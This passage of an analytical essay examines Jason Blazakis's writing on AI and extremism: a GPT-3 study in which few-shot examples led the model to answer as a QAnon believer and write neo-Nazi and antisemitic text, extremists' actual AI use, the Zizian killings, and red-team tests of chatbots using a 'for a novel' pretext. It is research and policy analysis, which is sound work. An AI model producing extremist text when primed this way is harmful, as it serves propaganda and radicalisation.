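McGuffie and Newhouse wrote that follow-up in September 2020, without Blazakis. A fine-tuned GPT-2 took hours to make and could produce only one kind of text. The white supremacist version always sounded like a manifesto and was hard to turn into an Islamist version. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, removed most of this labour, because a user could put a few examples in the prompt and the model would produce more text like them.

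McGuffie and Newhouse's clearest demonstration involved QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers when the prompt contained only questions about QAnon. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same questions, it answered as a believer would. They also got it to continue threads in the style of a defunct neo-Nazi forum and to write antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions. To avoid picking only the best results, they printed outputs from the first or second attempt.

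This experiment is better than the keyword tests of 2019 because it compares the same questions with and without the examples. Still, the two authors themselves judged whether the text would pass on an extremist forum. They recommended surveying readers in future work, so the gap in the first study remained a year later.

They called OpenAI's safeguards strong. The company had kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could monitor how people used it. But they worried that somebody would build an equivalent without safeguards, and thought efficient weaponisation would then be "likely". People have since built many such models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, all free to download, and judged the newest to be not far behind those of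 the big companies. Lack of access may have held extremists back in 2020, but it no longer does.

### How extremists have used generative AI

Extremists use these tools, and some started early. The Islamic State released a guide to using generative AI securely in 2023, and a media group linked to al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop in February 2024, according to ADF Magazine (2026), a military magazine covering Africa. The Islamic State's Afghan branch published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters after attacks in March and May 2024. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described an Islamic State supporter who used an open-source AI tool to spread propaganda translated into English.

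But early experiments such as the synthetic newsreaders did not become routine. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, a review of the cases for the same network, the security consultant David Wells (2025) called adoption "largely ad hoc and experimental". Far-right groups made more use of AI images and video, but one analysis of British far-right accounts on X found AI content in only about 2% of posts between January and May 2025. Organised criminals, who can get the same tools, adopted them faster, mainly for fraud. This fits poorly with CTEC's premise that the most radical communities are among the first to adopt new technology.

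The true share could be higher than 2%, because the count depends on recognising AI content, and text of the kind CTEC worked on is the hardest to recognise. A paragraph on a forum is harder to spot than a synthetic newsreader. If language models had industrialised propaganda, as the 2019 title put it, the total amount of terrorist material online should have jumped, but Wells found little evidence of a surge. That finding is more reliable than the 2% figure because posts can be counted without knowing who wrote them.

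Part of the explanation may be that writing propaganda was never the hard part. CSIS argues that AI makes propaganda much cheaper to produce and translate but does not guarantee that it will persuade anyone, since most propaganda fails and many people who see it reject it. The 2019 study measured production but not persuasion, so it could not have shown this.

In the study, CTEC also pictured organisations flooding the internet, whereas many of the recent cases involve one person asking a chatbot for help. A 16-year-old who stabbed people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had used AI to prepare and to draft his manifesto. The manifesto is close to the document CTEC had its models write, except that an attacker produced it for himself. A man arrested in New York that June for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks said AI had helped him make it. Wells cautions that some of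 these incidents may not count as terrorism, and he found none in which AI supplied something that would have been hard to get elsewhere.

Other writers are more worried. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) reported a surge that year in the use of AI in plots and attacks, and argued that researchers had paid too much attention to propaganda and too little to planning. The Atlantic Council warns that extremist chatbots could groom sympathisers one by one, with human recruiters stepping in only at the end. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported a study suggesting that about a third of chatbots might assist with an attack if asked in the right way. The first of these is evidence of a change already under way. The other two concern what the tools could do, as did CTEC's evidence in 2019.

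Most specialists who have studied actual use take a position in between. Adam Hadley, who runs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, said terrorists use AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", though he was also vouching for his own group's forecast. CSIS expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, agree that AI only moderately worsens the more likely dangers, such as propaganda and planning, but point out that small gains in efficiency can compound. That seems the right reading of the record so far. If it is, the 2019 warning was correct about what the technology could do but too confident about how much extremists would rely on it.

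As more people use chatbots in place of search engines, Wells expects AI to appear in more terrorism cases, whether or not it makes terrorists more capable. That will make it harder to judge how much AI helped them. This is already a problem in the case of a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect learned about making an explosive rocket from ChatGPT and YouTube, which leaves open how much he needed the chatbot.

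## What does he say about AI now, and how well does it hold up?

Blazakis returned to AI in 2026, mainly through his old subject, terrorist financing. *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models* (Blazakis, 2026), a February briefing for the London security think tank RUSI, examines how extremists could use chatbots to raise and hide funds. He also discussed it in a recorded webinar with Tom Keatinge, who runs RUSI's finance and security centre. He is cautious in the briefing, calling AI "an evolution rather than a revolution" in illicit finance and admitting that there are few confirmed cases of terrorists using it to raise money.

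His remarks to ACAMS Today in May are broader, and he qualifies his claims less. The magazine printed an edited excerpt of the conversation, so it may have cut some of his caveats.

### People who worship AI and people who fear it

Blazakis told the magazine that several groups now either worship language models or see AI as a godlike threat to human existence. He fears that worshippers could turn violent if someone took their model away, because members of a cult may lash out when an outsider threatens their world. He cited the Islamic State as an example of where extreme religion can lead.

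He named no group that worships an AI model, and no violence that followed the loss of a model. AI companies regularly retire old models, so if worshippers often reacted violently, there should be cases to cite by now. So many people use chatbots that even a very rare reaction could lead to an attack, but for now this is a guess.

The worry fits his background. He told ACAMS Today that domestic extremists are the most dangerous threat to the United States because the government has no list to put them on. It would have no list for a homegrown AI cult either.

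He did have an example of people who fear AI, the Zizians. They are a small offshoot of the rationalists, a community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area that is interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. Blazakis said that "because of this worldview, they've carried out several attacks throughout the country". No court has yet established that they carried out the attacks, and there is little public evidence that beliefs about AI were the cause.

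### The criminal cases

In the Associated Press report *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, Ramer (2026) counted six deaths linked to the group, including those of two members. All the murder cases were still awaiting trial in autumn 2026.

The violence began in Vallejo, California, in November 2022. The group's landlord, Curtis Lind, had sued over unpaid rent. By his account, several people attacked and stabbed him, and he shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, under a California rule that can hold people responsible for a death their crime provokes. Their trial is due to start in January 2027. Lind died in a second stabbing in January 2025, before he could testify. Prosecutors have charged an associate of the group with his murder and allege the motive was to silence him.

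Rita and Richard Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with first-degree murder. According to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026), investigators linked ballistic evidence from the house to shell casings behind her Vermont home and found a list on her phone of mistakes made in the killing. The district attorney conceded that he had no "smoking gun". Michelle Zajko denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

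Three days after Lind's death, US Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont carrying two Zizians, Ophelia Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut. Maland and Bauckholt died in the shootout that followed. Prosecutors have charged Youngblut with murder and are seeking the death penalty. She pleaded not guilty (WBUR, *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges*, 2025). Zajko is charged with providing the gun.

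Prosecutors have not charged Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities call the group's leader, with any of the killings. LaSota faces trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland and a federal gun charge. The judge in the federal case has granted a defence request for a competency evaluation. LaSota's lawyers say their client denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

### How much do beliefs about AI explain?

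The victims from outside the group were a landlord who was in a rent dispute and due to testify, a member's parents, killed amid a family rift, and a border agent, killed during a traffic stop. Nothing in the reported facts connects their deaths to AI. The Pennsylvania prosecutor, who has spent more time on the Zajko case than any commentator, said he could not "figure out what led to this point".

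Beliefs about AI probably do more to explain how the group came together. *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians* (Ratliff, 2025), a WIRED investigation, describes most of the people involved as starting out as idealists who saw a world "beset by existential threats". Someone who thinks that all sentient life is at stake may find it easier to justify violence. But the Zizians also held radical views on veganism, anarchism and gender, and had a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have conflicting interests, so the influence of their beliefs about AI is hard to isolate. Futurism's *Dark Beginnings* adds that it is unclear how much LaSota's ideas influenced her followers.

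Blazakis's own standards count against his reading of the Zizians. He refuses to call Mexican cartels terrorists because they kill for money and have no political aim. Stabbing a landlord over rent, or to stop him testifying, would be ordinary crime by that test, whatever the attackers believed about AI. An analyst in his old office who proposed a listing had to explain on one page why the violence amounted to terrorism, which would be difficult to do for the Zizians using public information.

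He also said that people who worship AI and people who see it as both godlike and an existential threat are "equally dangerous". He was talking about cult-like groups, but a reader could easily take him to mean anyone who worries about AI, and that would be badly wrong. Many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies think advanced AI could endanger humanity. The Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist organisation whose events LaSota attended, stopped inviting her years before the first death. Because fear of AI is so common and violence over it so rare, the fear is almost useless as a warning sign.

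*Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, suggests a different route to violence, arguing that AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has historically begun, partly by reordering labour markets. This is also theory, but job loss seems a more likely source of future violence than cults because it could affect far more people.

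### Banks, AI companies and government in one room

Blazakis wants a "troika" in which bank compliance staff meet with officials and with the safety teams of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He did not spell out what each would contribute, but a case from his briefing makes it fairly clear. Suppose Hamas poses as a charity raising money to rebuild cultural heritage. The AI company might notice one account writing appeals for many different audiences. The bank would see the donations arrive and then leave for an odd destination. The government might know from intelligence who really runs the charity. The appeals or the transfer could be innocent, but both together, combined with knowing who runs the charity, could be enough to stop the money.

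Blazakis thinks the main obstacle is the US government's reluctance to share intelligence. Agencies want to protect their sources, and before 9/11 the FBI and the CIA did not even trust each other. He argues that officials can describe a new method of moving money without revealing how they learned of it. He asked them to do this before the 2026 World Cup, when he feared an attack by Iran or its proxies. Methods are easier to release than names but less useful, because a bank that knows terrorists pose as heritage charities still has to work out which charities are fronts.

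Partnerships of this kind face obstacles besides secrecy. Project CRAAFT's *Research Briefings* includes work by Rūta Bajarūnaitė on the legal, technical and security obstacles. Blazakis notes that AI companies must weigh their users' privacy, and that their safety teams are very small compared with those of the social media companies.

Parts of the troika already exist. Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce brings government and the financial sector together, and Blazakis says Australia, Singapore and others have adopted the British model. Technology companies have the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which runs a shared database of digital fingerprints so that one platform can recognise terrorist material that another has found. Project CRAAFT, the EU-funded programme that published his briefing, aims to build a network that includes police and financial intelligence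 units, according to GLOBSEC's *CRAAFT Project*. Blazakis adds AI companies to these efforts. In the briefing he floated bringing them into a working group inside a body like the British taskforce, which sounds more practical than founding a new one.

Given his own career, Blazakis should notice that his plan includes no legal review of the evidence. Lawyers from three departments read the evidence before his office listed anyone, and he has come to value that review. A tip from an AI company to a bank would get nothing like it. A bank that hears that a customer's prompts look suspicious will be tempted to close the account, much as banks already turn away the relatives of listed terrorists, and the customer may never learn why. Blazakis's proposal needs the institutional safeguards and regulatory oversight that CSIS calls for alongside coordination between government and companies.

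### Mythos and bank encryption

Asked what was next in terrorist financing, Blazakis named Mythos, an Anthropic model that he said could "decrypt highly sophisticated encryption". He said Anthropic was then talking only about letting the government test it. He would have shared it with large banks too, so they could prepare for the day when someone leaked or stole it. He had in mind North Korea, whose sanctions he had worked on at the State Department. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and he fears that it could use a stolen model to rob banks and fund weapons of mass destruction.

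He gave no source for what Mythos could do, and his phrase could mean two different things. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can defeat it by finding a flaw in the underlying mathematics, which would affect everyone who uses that method, or a mistake in a particular piece of software, which the owner can patch. His advice is good if Mythos finds software mistakes, because a bank with early access could find and fix its own. But if Mythos breaks the mathematics, a bank can do little alone, since it has to use the same methods as everyone it exchanges data with.

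Thieves often don't need to break encryption. The documented North Korean cases in his briefing involve AI-written emails that trick people into giving up access. Such emails are a more immediate danger to a bank than a stolen copy of Mythos, and staff can prepare for them without seeing the model.

Wider access also increases risk, because each additional organisation could leak something. The risk is smaller if banks use a model on Anthropic's servers and never hold a copy, but they could still leak what they learned from it or lose control of an account.

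Anthropic has since moved some way towards what he asked for. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it let cybersecurity organisations apply for access.

### Learning how criminals could use the tools

Blazakis told ACAMS Today that financial investigators now need to understand AI, a skill he ranks second only to communication. He wants banks to try "red teaming", or posing as criminals to see what gets through. This is the most useful of his four points, and it requires no new law or partnership.

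It also follows from the limits of sanctions work. Checking customers against a sanctions list catches only those the government has already named. A chatbot can help an unlisted group invent a charity with a new name, a website and a plausible history, so investigators have to recognise such a group by its behaviour.

Alexe (2026) writes in *Agentic Smurfing* that by late 2025, fundraisers for Hamas and for the Islamic State's Afghan branch had begun to launder cryptocurrency in more automated, high-frequency patterns, and that AI agents could split large donations into tiny payments across several blockchains. If a $50,000 donation arrived as 1,000 payments of $50, a bank that flags only single payments above $1,000 would miss all of it, while a bank that adds up the payments reaching each account within a day would catch it. A red team could find out in an afternoon which kind of system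 its bank has. Ordinary software can split payments too, so the test is worth running even if terrorists never use AI agents to do it.

For the briefing, Blazakis asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for material to promote Hamas's financial needs. He then asked them, supposedly for a novel, to name businesses in a New Jersey county that could launder drug money. All three refused both requests. He calls the test rudimentary and notes that real terrorists wouldn't say they were from Hamas. A harder test would ask for a fundraising appeal for a heritage charity without mentioning Hamas, but a chatbot should write that because real charities ask for the same thing, so refusals can't settle how safe these systems are.

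He also compared the three companies' written rules and found Google's the most detailed on money laundering. He quotes a promise to "prohibit fraudulent transactions" and "report suspicious activities", which is odd wording for a chatbot and reads like a financial firm's terms. He may have quoted the wrong company's terms, since a cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google is also called Gemini.

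Blazakis recommends that regulators require regular tests of language models, much as they require stress tests of banks. This rule would be easiest to apply to large companies that run their own chatbots. But extremists can also download a model and run it privately, where no company can refuse a request or report the user. His briefing didn't test any downloadable models, and a bank's red team should include them in its tests.
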